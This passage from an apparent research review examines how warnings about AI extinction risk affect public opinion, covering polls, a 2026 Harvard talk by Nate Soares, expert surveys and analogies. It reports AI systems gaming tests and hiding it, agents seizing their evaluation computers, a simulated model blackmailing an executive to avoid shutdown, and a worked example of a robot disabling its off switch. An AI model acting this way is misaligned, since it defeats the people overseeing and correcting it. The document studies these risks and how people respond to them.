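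If readers move a quarter of the way toward whatever figure they see, the choice matters a great deal:

| Reader's starting estimate | After reading 5% | After reading 16.2% | After reading 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 4.8% | 13.3% |
| 11% | 9.5% | 12.3% | 20.8% |
| 24% | 19.3% | 22.1% | 30.5% |
| 50% | 38.8% | 41.6% | 50% |

The table is based on the assumption that people find every figure equally credible, which they may not. Someone who puts the risk at 1% might accept an estimate of 5% from a survey of thousands but dismiss an estimate of 50% from one person.

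An experiment could test this by randomly assigning people to read one of four texts: one saying that experts are worried, without giving a number, one saying that experts put the risk at 5%, one saying that they put it at 50%, and one on an unrelated topic. If the number causes the change, the 5% text should lower high estimates and raise low ones, the 50% text should raise nearly all estimates, and the text without a number should do neither. If people ignore experts, estimates should be similar in all four groups. The unrelated text is essential because people who give an unusually high answer the first time tend to give a lower one the second time, whatever they read.

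Further groups could read the same warning from named individuals. A commenter on the AI Impacts poll suggested Hinton, Bengio and Elon Musk, with the sceptic Yann LeCun for comparison. Another group could see 5% presented as a randomly generated number before giving their estimates, to separate anchoring from learning. If their estimates fell as far as those of the group that heard 5% from experts, expertise would explain little of the drop.

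Such a study would need about 160 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 4.75 points, assuming a standard deviation of 15 points. If readers moved only a tenth of the way toward the expert figure, it would need about 1,000 per group for the same chance of detecting the change.

### Why climate consensus is a poor model

For years, climate campaigners have told the public that about 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate, because much of the public thinks the share is lower. According to the gateway belief model, telling people the true share raises their estimate of scientific agreement. The higher estimate then strengthens their own belief in climate change and their worry about it, which eventually increases their support for action.

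The largest international test supports the first step much more than the later ones. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, reports an experiment with 10,527 people. Beforehand, participants underestimated the 97% consensus by an average of 12 percentage points. The consensus message raised their estimates by 0.47 standard deviations relative to a control group. Belief that climate change is real rose by 0.06, belief that humans cause it by 0.10 and worry by 0.05. Support for public action rose by 0.02, which the researchers treat as weak evidence that the message had no direct effect on support.

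Put another way, a random reader of the message had about a 63% chance of perceiving more scientific agreement than a random member of the control group, but only a 53% chance of believing more strongly that humans were responsible. The message mainly changed what people thought scientists believed, and had less effect on their own beliefs. Contrary to a common fear, it didn't backfire among right-leaning people or those with little trust in climate scientists. Both groups corrected their estimates of scientific agreement more than others did, having started further from the truth. The participants came from convenience samples recruited online, and 68% had a degree, so the averages may not hold for whole populations.

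A second version of the message, which added that 88% of surveyed climate experts call climate change a crisis, worked no better than the first. The researchers suggest that 88% may be too low to be persuasive, because even a little visible dissent can weaken a consensus message. They also point out that participants had guessed 84% beforehand, so there was little to correct.

Either explanation makes the method less promising for AI, because AI experts agree less than 88% of the time even on a mild claim. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Well-known figures such as Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng reject the extinction warnings outright.

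Climate messages work by telling people that experts are more convinced than they thought, but people may overestimate how worried AI researchers are. The typical member of the public already gives a higher probability of extinction than the typical researcher, and if they assume that researchers share their view, the 5% figure will reassure them. None of the AI polls described here asked people to guess what experts believe, so nobody knows how common that assumption is. The climate and AI figures also measure different things. "97% agree" describes how many scientists accept a claim, whereas "5%" describes how likely a typical researcher thinks an event is. A reader who confuses the two could think that 95% of experts see no danger.

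Experts might come closer to agreeing on a narrower claim, such as that the risk is too large to ignore. The 2023 statement attempted something similar, with a list of names instead of a percentage. But readers can't tell from the list how many experts declined to sign.

Consensus messages about AI can make people more optimistic. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments by researchers at three American universities. The messages raised perceived consensus, which was associated with more favourable beliefs about AI and more hope. Through these, the messages had indirect effects on support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness, both of which were greater. If the researchers randomised only the messages, as is usual, the later links are correlations that another cause could explain. The experiments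 concerned AI that benefits society, so they provide little evidence about warnings. A message that experts fear extinction could raise perceived consensus just as well, but it would be unlikely to give people hope.

### Does it matter who delivers the message?

An argument from expert opinion assumes that people respond differently to experts than to others. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) is the closest test of this assumption on the subject of AI. It randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a message that AI helps the environment, a message that AI harms it, or no message. Half of the messages came from a scientist and half from a journalist, and the source made hardly any difference.

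The content of the message affected people's expectations much more than who delivered it. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative text lowered people's expectations of AI's environmental impact by about 29 points, and the positive text raised them by about 21. The negative text lowered expectations by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and 30.4 when it came from a journalist. Of the many outcomes measured, only people's preference for an AI-enabled fridge differed clearly by messenger (p = 0.036). Testing twenty outcomes would produce about one such result by chance.

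Although the negative text was about energy and emissions, it also lowered expectations of AI's effect on humanity in general by 10.5 points. Concrete information about a familiar harm can evidently affect people's view of AI as a whole, without appealing to catastrophe.

However, the journalists in this experiment were reporting what scientists had found, so both versions carried scientific authority. The finding doesn't show that readers would treat a professor and a company boss alike, or that expertise doesn't matter on a question as hard to check as extinction. People can picture a data centre using electricity, but they may have little to go on except the speaker when judging the probability that AI ends humanity.

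### The charge that warnings are hype

Company leaders were among the most prominent signatories of the 2023 statement, and critics soon argued that these leaders had something to gain. Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that large technology companies were stoking fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI. In the same month LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would entrench their own position. A simpler charge is that calling a product dangerous enough to end the world also advertises its power.

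The charge has some force against the companies. A chief executive who says the technology could kill everyone but keeps building it gives people reason to suspect that the warning is insincere. The charge has much less force against the warning itself, which could be true even if it were self-serving. Hinton had left Google that May, saying he wanted to speak freely about the dangers, Bengio is a university professor, and neither McKibben nor Kane sells AI. The thousands of researchers whose median answer was 5% were responding to a survey, which does little to promote a product. Companies can also have commercial reasons to play down the dangers. One that gives away its models, as Meta did at the time, may want to avoid warnings that might lead to restrictions.

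These replies may satisfy someone who follows the whole argument. But none of these studies directly measures whether members of the public raise the objection, or whether it stops a warning from working. The closest figure is from a 2023 AIPI poll, which found that 82% of voters didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI. That distrust could, however, make the executives' warnings more alarming, because a voter might think that if even these people admit the danger, it must be real.

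Rethink Priorities sorted objections to the statement into categories, none of which concerned the signatories' motives. This is slight evidence against the idea that suspicion of hype is a common reason for disagreeing, although respondents were explaining their reaction to a sentence and may not have been thinking about who had signed it. The public has also had years since then to hear the accusation of hype. Engagious's messages did better after it replaced the names of company leaders with a real incident, but adding the incident could explain the improvement equally well as removing the names.

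A direct test would show all participants the same warning, randomly attributed to the head of an AI company, an academic with no stake in one, or nobody. It would have to ask about perceived risk before asking about the speaker's motives, since the question about motives could itself make participants suspicious.

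## The argument from goals and power: a public talk at Harvard in 2026

An argument from expert opinion can persuade only people who trust the experts. Listeners can check the reasoning of the instrumental-goal argument for themselves, but it is more abstract and takes longer to explain. Short versions haven't done especially well. Wilson's readers gave the instrumental-goal text the lowest average of the four, and arguments about dangerous agents ranked in the middle of the AI Impacts poll.

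The closest thing to a test of a long version of the argument was a public talk at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the average estimate of the risk among surveyed audience members rose from 50.5% before the talk to 56.9% after it.

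### From a harmless goal to a catastrophe

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against change, unless designers explicitly counteract these tendencies. In a talk that year, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gave the example of a chess-playing robot. It can't play if someone switches it off, so it will resist. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

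The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) later made the reasoning more precise in *The Superintelligent Will*, which defends two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine's only final goal might be to calculate the digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's examples are survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

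To get from these theses to a catastrophe, a speaker has to defend four claims:

1. An AI system pursues a goal, choosing actions that it predicts will achieve it.
2. Survival and resources help with most goals, so the system has reason to seek them.
3. Its goal differs from what people want.
4. It becomes capable enough to win a conflict with people.

A small calculation shows how the claims fit together. Suppose a robot's only goal is to play as many chess games as possible, and there is a 10% chance that its owner will switch it off tonight. If it stays on, it will play 1,000 more games, and disabling the switch would take as long as five games.

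leave the switch alone: 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 expected games

disable the switch: 1,000 − 5 = 995 expected games

The robot does better by disabling the switch, although nobody gave it the goal of surviving. A different goal could reverse the result. If its designers had counted defying the owner as a loss of 200 games, disabling the switch would be worth only 795 games, and the robot would leave it alone.

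A lack of power could also keep the robot obedient. If a failed attempt would get it switched off for good, trying is worth 995 games multiplied by the chance of success, which is more than 900 only if that chance is above about 90%. A weak robot may therefore behave exactly like one that shares its owner's goals. Bostrom makes a similar point about a machine that calculates pi, which might cooperate with people until it expects that destroying them would let it calculate more digits.

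Both writers allow for exceptions. Omohundro mentions odd goals, such as the goal of turning oneself off. Bostrom notes that an agent may lose more than it gains by seizing resources if it lacks the technology to do so easily or has equally powerful rivals. But even an agent with a modest goal may keep seeking resources. A machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips, for example, could go on acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had counted correctly.

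### Where listeners object

Omohundro at first expected audiences to accept the reasoning and start discussing safe designs. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) instead describes audience members standing up, red in the face, and screaming things like "economics doesn't describe intelligence". Other critics said the reasoning applied only to evolved or emotional systems, or that it treated machines as if they were human. Omohundro's nine-year-old nephew easily explained the reasoning to his friends.

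Most objections target one of the four claims, and a listener who rejects any of them can reject the conclusion.

| Claim | Common objection | Usual reply |
|---|---|---|
| The AI pursues a goal. | AI is a tool and doesn't want anything. | A system that plans and acts to finish a task can cause harm without feelings or desires. |
| Survival and resources help. | Only evolved creatures have a survival instinct. | The system needs no instinct, because it can't finish its task once someone switches it off. |
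| Its goal differs from ours. | It does what people program it to do, or a truly intelligent machine would know better. | Developers train modern AI without writing its goals directly, and understanding what people want is different from pursuing it. |
| It can win a conflict. | People can switch it off, or such AI is too far away to matter. | A capable system could foresee the attempt and prevent it, and preparation takes time. |

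The objection that AI has no goals is right about many systems. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, reads Omohundro's paper as a claim about the kinds of AI that already existed. An ordinary chess program only searches for good moves. It has no model of its plug or its owner, so it can't plan to stop its owner from unplugging it. The argument from goals and power is much stronger for an AI agent that runs code, browses the web and plans over many steps.

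The claim that an AI's goals will differ from ours needs the most support from outside the argument. Orthogonality means that a highly intelligent machine could have terrible goals, but not that any particular machine will. A speaker therefore has to explain how developers build AI and why that process would produce the wrong goals.

Greater intelligence may also not give an AI the power to defeat humanity. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that every intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that newer models are more intelligent than older ones in the ordinary sense of the word, and that at some point they will surpass people. That answers the doubt about whether intelligence can keep growing, but leaves open how much an AI could do before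 it had to run slow experiments or get people to build things for it.

### What the Harvard audience heard

Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments collected from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. Kestin asked, for example, whether language models might be safer than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing and so may better understand human values. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

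*Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026), a report in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, describes an event full of analogies and examples. Soares opened with an analogy about mad scientists who breed highly intelligent "razor crabs" and plan to put them in charge of factories and weapons. He used the crabs to illustrate the point that developers grow AI systems without understanding what goes on inside them.

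Soares spent much of the rest of the talk on why an AI's goals would differ from ours. Evolution gave people a sex drive because it led to children, he argued, and people now use birth control to satisfy the drive without having them. In the same way, training can give an AI a goal that only resembles the one its developers intended. A coding agent asked to fix a program sometimes changes the tests the program is failing instead. When the user complains, Soares said, it apologises and sometimes does the same thing again, but hides it better.

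To support the claim about capability, Soares compared AI to early humans, who started with nothing on the savannah and eventually built nuclear weapons. An AI that could improve its own code might make similar progress much faster.

The idea that almost any goal leads an AI to seek resources played a smaller part. The clearest case was Soares's example of a social media AI meant to keep users happy, which might find artificial users easier to please, produce ever more of them, and consume the Sun for energy. The Tech's report doesn't mention the other half of the idea, that an AI would resist being switched off. The report also doesn't separate the talk from the conversation, so the balance of arguments in the 13-minute talk may have been different.

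The book also mixes its methods. Harvard University's event page, *Harvard Science Book Talk* (2026), advertises both theory and "one possible extinction scenario". According to 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026), the presenter of a video about the book finished the book more worried than before, but couldn't forget an analogy Soares makes with a plane.

Kestin and Soares therefore measured what happened to people who attended an event that included an instrumental-goal argument. The result might have been quite different if the audience had heard only Bostrom's two theses.

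### How far the audience moved

Attendees answered the same anonymous questions on their phones before and after the event. The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Attendees chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". Of about 180 people in the hall, 129 took the first survey and 113 took the second. Kestin and Soares could match the two surveys for 89 people.

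Of those 89 people, 29 chose a higher range afterwards, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one. If people who changed their answers were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 8,500 times, so chance is a very poor explanation for the rise.

Some of the 29 people who moved up jumped at least two ranges. Kestin and Soares calculated averages from the midpoint of each range, and neighbouring midpoints are at most 20 points apart. To raise the overall average by 6.4 points, the 29 must have gone up by more than 21 points on average.

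Kestin and Soares also report that the median rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the change sound larger than it was. The share of people choosing 40% or more rose only from 57% to 65%. People chose from ranges, and the median can only be the midpoint of a range, so a few people moving from one range to the next were enough to raise it by 20 points. As with the buttons in the AI Impacts poll, the ranges also hide some individual changes and exaggerate others.

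Agreement with the 2023 extinction statement also rose, from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. Average confidence in the risk estimate rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. People whose estimates went up tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign of real belief change. But a fluent speaker can make people more certain whether or not the reasoning is good, and someone trying to please the speaker could report both a higher estimate and more confidence.

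The study had no control group, so it can't show how the same people would have answered after an hour on AI and jobs, or after an hour with a sceptic. Outside news is an unlikely cause of the rise, because little else can have happened to the audience in an hour. But some may have raised their estimates because they had just spent an evening thinking about a danger, or because the people around them seemed worried. Anonymity reduced the pressure to agree with the speaker but, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge, couldn't remove it. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, so he had an interest in finding that the talk worked.

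Forty people took the first survey but had no matching second survey. Some may have left early because they were unconvinced. If none of the 40 changed their minds, the average rise across all 129 would be about 4.4 points.

The audience was also unusual. They had chosen to attend a talk about a book subtitled *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, and their average estimate beforehand was about 50%, compared with 24% in the AI Impacts poll. Some of that gap is due to the wording of the question, which asked the audience about the risk if companies proceed unimpeded. Someone who expects governments to step in could put that risk at 70% but the overall risk at 10%. If that person gave a higher answer after the talk, they might support regulation more without having changed their P(doom).

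### What the audience already knew

After the event, Kestin and Soares asked how much people had previously heard or read about arguments that AI could threaten humanity. The less people had heard, the more their estimates tended to rise.

| Prior familiarity | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
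| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One more person had heard nothing at all, and also went up.

The groups more familiar with the subject may have changed their estimates little because they had met the arguments before and had already adjusted their beliefs. That is more likely than their having started too close to 100% to move, since the groups arrived with similar estimates. Kestin and Soares also suggest that the experts may have been better able to follow the counterarguments in the conversation.

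The evidence for a pattern among experts is weak, because only two of the ten moved. If experts were as likely to go up as people who had heard a great deal (22%), there would still be about an 8% chance that none of the ten went up. The result for people who knew a little is firmer, since nine of the 15 (60%) went up and none went down. But with a group that small, the result is compatible with a true share anywhere from about a third to more than four-fifths.

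People were also asked about their familiarity only after the event, so the talk itself could have influenced which group they put themselves in. Those who found its ideas more surprising might have been more likely to say they had known "a little" beforehand rather than "a great deal". Asking the question in the first survey would have avoided this.

Even the people in the hall who were least familiar with the subject weren't typical of the public, because nearly all of them had heard something about it and all had chosen to attend. The result suggests that a talk can change the views of interested newcomers, but it doesn't show whether a talk would do the same for people who had to be persuaded to attend.

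### AI experts who don't know the argument

The experts at Harvard were people who said they knew the arguments about AI risk very well, and they needn't have worked in AI. Professional AI researchers can be experts in the opposite sense. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 people with professional experience, published papers or graduate training in machine learning. About two-thirds were academic researchers and 9% worked on AI safety. Just 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The abstract describes the 21% as those who had "heard of" it, which understates how many had.)

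Not knowing the name didn't always mean rejecting the idea. In the same survey, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. To find the common objections, Field used the AI model Claude to extract them from 42 interviews with researchers, then turned the main ones into statements. Agreement was widespread but well short of universal:

| Statement | Agreed |
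|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. | 43% |
| Human-level AI is too far away to be worth worrying about. | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives. | 37% |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly. | 35% |

"Human-level AI" in the table refers to the survey's more demanding definition, AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. AI has improved since the survey, and fewer people may now think such systems are far off.

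Those who thought of AI as a tool were also more likely to think that people could switch it off and that warnings were exaggerated. Answering one of these objections may therefore do little to persuade them, because they still hold the others.

People who knew the safety literature were less likely to hold these views. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research. It is also plausible that people who already worry about AI are more likely to read the research. Only about 23 respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and some of them were probably safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited through a safety fellowship. The Harvard survey found no clear link between familiarity and the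 estimates people gave when they arrived, though few firm sceptics probably attended.

Field also tested whether reading could change experts' minds. Each respondent read one of four texts, chosen at random: a summary of fears about AI by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but no text had a clear effect. Respondents rated Russell's summary the most plausible and convincing.

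This is weak evidence that experts can't be persuaded. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. If Field had compared only their final answers, two texts would have had to differ by about one point on the five-point scale for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. None of the texts was a plain statement of the instrumental-goal argument, so the study can't show how experts would respond to one.

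Experts are a different audience because they can compare a general claim with the systems they work on. One respondent complained that the reading had "no evidence", and another that it drew naive conclusions from a trend. Both complaints are about whether real systems will ever act to survive, not whether a goal gives an AI reason to do so.

Proponents have since tried to supply that evidence. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026) introduces three lectures by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that current training produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. In one incident, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their own evaluation. Christiano thinks this followed nearly the same course as an attempted AI takeover, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles or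 aim for complete control. Such cases make it harder to deny that AI can pursue a goal in unwanted ways, but they provide less support for the claim that an AI could defeat everyone who tried to stop it.

### A few lines or an hour

The short texts and the Harvard event may have had different results partly because a listener can reject the argument at any of its four claims. Suppose a listener has a 70% chance of accepting each claim, whatever they think of the others. The chance of accepting all four is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. If a speaker has time to answer objections and raises each chance to 90%, the chance of accepting all four becomes 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which is nearly three times as high.

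A short text leaves most objections unanswered. A reader who thinks "just switch it off" may stop there, while someone at the Harvard talk could ask Soares about it and hear his reply. Replies may matter even when a warning is presented with criticism. In the AI Impacts poll, estimates mostly fell when objections appeared under the arguments without any answer. At Harvard, Kestin also raised objections, but Soares could respond, and estimates mostly rose.

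Nobody has tested this explanation, and the Harvard event differed from the short polls in many other ways. Its audience had chosen the topic, saw the speaker in person and heard memorable examples. Any of these differences could explain the larger effect. An hour of examples like the razor crabs and the cheating software might have worked just as well without the instrumental-goal argument.

An experiment could separate some of these possibilities by randomly assigning newcomers to one of four recordings. The first would be a two-minute statement of the argument. The second would be an hour on the argument, with answers to objections but no analogies or real incidents. The third would be an hour on the analogies and incidents alone, and the fourth would be an hour on an unrelated topic. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 15 points, as assumed earlier for the AI Impacts poll,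 about 100 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a six-point difference. Detecting a three-point difference between the two hour-long warnings would take about 400 per group.

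## Analogies: nuclear weapons, a second species and the human mind

Nate Soares used an analogy when he asked his Harvard audience to imagine scientists who breed clever crabs and put them in charge of factories. Arguments by analogy are quick to make because listeners already have an opinion about the familiar case, so the speaker only has to persuade them that AI is similar enough for the same opinion to apply.

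### How an analogy works

A simple argument by analogy is: *Companies can't sell a new drug until they have tested it, because it might do harm that nobody foresaw. A new AI system might also do harm that nobody foresaw, so companies should have to test it first.* The speaker starts from the judgment, which most people share, that drugs should be tested before they are sold, and points out that AI could also do unforeseen harm. The speaker also assumes that the possibility of unforeseen harm is the reason drugs should be tested.

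Listeners can always find differences between AI and drugs, but most, such as packaging, don't matter. A difference defeats the analogy only if it bears on why drugs need testing. Someone might think drugs need testing because a patient can't reverse taking a pill, whereas a company can withdraw faulty software within an hour. That person can agree that AI might do unforeseen harm and still reject the conclusion that it needs testing.

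The choice of comparison can also affect people's judgment. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which people who thought of crime as a virus infecting their city favoured rehabilitation more than people who thought of it as a beast preying on the city. Cheng, Lee and colleagues also asked roughly 12,000 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like...". Those who compared AI to a thief tended to trust it less, and those who compared it to a god or a brain tended to trust it more. But someone who already distrusts AI, perhaps because a company trained a model on their paintings, may choose the word "thief" for that reason. Researchers have to supply the comparison themselves to learn whether it causes fear.

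### AI as nuclear weapons

Comparing AI to nuclear weapons mainly conveys the scale of the danger, since a single mistake could be catastrophic. It also suggests a remedy, since governments already control nuclear weapons through treaties and inspections. The comparison also makes it less puzzling that some of the people building AI are afraid of it, because several physicists who built the atomic bomb later campaigned to control it.

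The usual objection to comparing AI with nuclear weapons is that AI has thousands of uses besides destruction. Ordinary people would lose nothing if warheads were eliminated, but they could lose real benefits if AI were restricted. The world has also seen what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but has never seen an AI destroy a city. A speaker can answer the first point by noting that nuclear technology also provides electricity and cancer treatment, and that governments regulate it closely without giving those up. A speaker can answer the second by noting that Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt about the bomb in 1939, six years before anyone had exploded one.

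A harder problem for the nuclear analogy is that a bomb has no aims. A warhead stays in its silo until somebody launches it. The comparison therefore suits misuse, accidents and arms races much better than an AI that escapes human control. A listener who accepts it may conclude that AI only needs to be in the right hands, which would not help against a system that nobody controls.

Comparing AI to nuclear weapons could lower perceived risk. Suppose a listener puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 30% and the chance of nuclear war at 10%, since the world has avoided one for about 80 years. If she is persuaded that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons, she should lower her estimate for AI to 10%. The speaker meant to convey how bad an AI catastrophe would be, but she also drew a conclusion about how likely it is. Other listeners may rank the dangers against each other, as many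 people did when they rejected the 2023 extinction statement because other dangers seemed more pressing.

Nuclear weapons also bring to mind an arms race, which some people would want to win. The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019) describes a survey experiment by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe on this theme. All respondents read that, according to leading analysts, the United States and China were entering an AI arms race. Some then read one of three short news articles:

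- The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead, with a quotation from a national security official.
- The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Only the Musk article had a clear effect. It reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI, by 27% according to Zhang and Dafoe, but didn't clearly increase support for cooperating with China. The Hawking article made the same claim about war but changed neither answer. Three articles and two questions gave six chances of finding an effect by luck, so the one effect is only suggestive. The call to stay ahead didn't increase support for military investment, which is mild evidence against the worry that talk of a race makes the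 public want to race harder. However, even the control group had read about an arms race, and nobody answered a question about how likely a catastrophe was.

American views of the rivalry have also changed since then. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents rated the two countries' AI research about equally, leaning slightly towards China. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), three times as many people said China was ahead in AI as said the United States was, though many weren't sure. In the same survey, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. More people might now take a warning about an arms race as a reason to catch up.

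### AI as a more capable species

The species analogy starts from the power that humans have over other animals. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival depends on what people do with their forests. People who clear a forest for farmland usually do it because they want the land, not because they have anything against gorillas. The argument is that if AI systems become much more capable than humans, humans could end up in the gorillas' position.

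The second-species analogy conveys two ideas that the nuclear comparison leaves out. One is that greater intelligence can give a species power over physically stronger ones. The other is that a species can cause a catastrophe for another without hating it, if it is indifferent to the other's welfare and has a use for the same resources. The second idea is close to the instrumental-goal argument, but a listener can grasp it without following any reasoning about goals.

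Critics usually reply that gorillas didn't build humans, whereas people choose what to train an AI on, test it before releasing it and can withdraw it afterwards. Evolution also favoured animals that competed for food, territory and mates, and an AI has no such history. A defender can answer that developers only partly control what a system learns, as Soares argued with the example of birth control. But the defender is then arguing that AI will have the wrong goals, which the analogy can't support.

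Listeners can also think of dogs, many of which live comfortably under the power of a more intelligent species. They may then accept that AI will become more capable than humans but expect it to look after them well. The speaker has to explain why AI would treat people more like gorillas than like dogs, and the answer again depends on the AI's goals.

The two analogies are therefore likely to fail with different people. People who think of AI as a tool can accept the comparison to nuclear weapons, which are also tools, but will find it absurd to call a tool a species. Those who expect AI to have its own aims may find the species comparison natural and the nuclear one irrelevant.

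This is a guess, because hardly anyone has tested the nuclear or second-species analogy. In the AI Impacts poll, only about 45 people read the second-species argument, and it ranked in the middle at raising P(doom). Wilson tested a different analogy, about a child who inherits a company. None of the other experiments described here isolates either one's effect on how likely people think an AI catastrophe is.

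### Describing AI as if it thinks

If the species analogy works only on people who see AI as something that acts, everyday language about AI might make people more receptive to it. Journalists and companies often write that a model "thinks", "decides" or "wants". Critics of this anthropomorphic language worry that it exaggerates what AI can do and feeds people's fears.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human terms affects readers. They recruited Americans with no background in computer science through Prolific and analysed the answers of 815 who passed a reading test. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles. Some read about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and others about recommendation systems,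 such as the one that suggests films on Netflix.

Each set of articles came in two versions with the same content. For example, the human-like version said that nobody fully understood how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the neutral version said that nobody fully understood "the mechanisms behind them". Hou and colleagues compared how far readers of the two versions changed their answers on 13 measures, including whether humans might lose control of AI, who is responsible when it causes harm, and whether it is good for society. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured little or no difference on 12 measures and was inconclusive on the other, whether AI would match human teachers.

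They reached this conclusion with Bayes factors, which compare two explanations by how well each predicted the results. A Bayes factor of 7 in favour of "the wording doesn't matter" means that the results were seven times as likely if the wording had no effect as if it had one. Someone who started at 50:50 should then give odds of 7 to 1, or about 88%, that the wording has no effect. Hou and colleagues call a factor above 3 moderate evidence and a factor above 10 strong evidence, and treat anything between ⅓ and 3 as inconclusive. An ordinary significance test can fail to find an effect, but it can't provide this kind of support for there being none.

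The combined evidence favoured no effect by a factor of 7.1 for loss of control and 8.2 for AI's impact on society. These figures depend on how large an effect the researchers thought plausible. For the questions with five-point scales, they assumed that real effects would typically be up to about half a point, so a much smaller effect could look like none. The evidence was weaker for language models alone, and inconclusive on loss of control.

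The experiment tested wording, not an argument. Both versions came from neutral articles explaining how the technology works, and neither tried to persuade anyone that AI has a mind or might pursue its own aims. Most participants had used a chatbot, so they may already have had a view on whether such systems think. Writers who warn about AI probably gain or lose little, at least immediately, by replacing "decides" with "outputs".

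### A packet of warnings

Hou and colleagues gave another 97 of the 815 participants a packet of frightening articles, to check that a single session of reading could change anyone's mind. Nuclear weapons made up a small part of it. One excerpt describes how Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, refused to let his submarine's captain fire a nuclear torpedo near Cuba in 1962, then warns that AI may soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. The packet also covered power-seeking, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and a simulation in which an AI model blackmailed an executive to avoid being shut down. It thus combined an analogy with expert opinion, the instrumental-goal argument and a vivid story.

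Readers' opinion of AI's effect on society worsened (a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a real change), and they trusted safety testing less (a factor of about 37). The result was inconclusive on loss of control, the question closest to catastrophic risk.

For this packet, Hou and colleagues only compared answers before and after reading. That is a particular problem for loss of control, because they asked different questions each time. Beforehand, participants judged mild statements, such as that AI can influence people's opinions. Afterwards, they judged more extreme ones, such as that humans may become unable to turn advanced AI off. People agree less readily with extreme statements, so the score could fall even if they had become more worried. It fell for every packet:

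| Packet | Readers | Favourable view of AI's social impact | Faith in safety testing | Concern about loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 175 | +0.13 | +0.18 | −0.29 |
| Language models, neutral wording | 162 | +0.13 | +0.27 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 191 | +0.10 | +0.16 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, neutral wording | 190 | +0.05 | +0.13 | −0.69 |
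| Catastrophic risks | 97 | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.14 |

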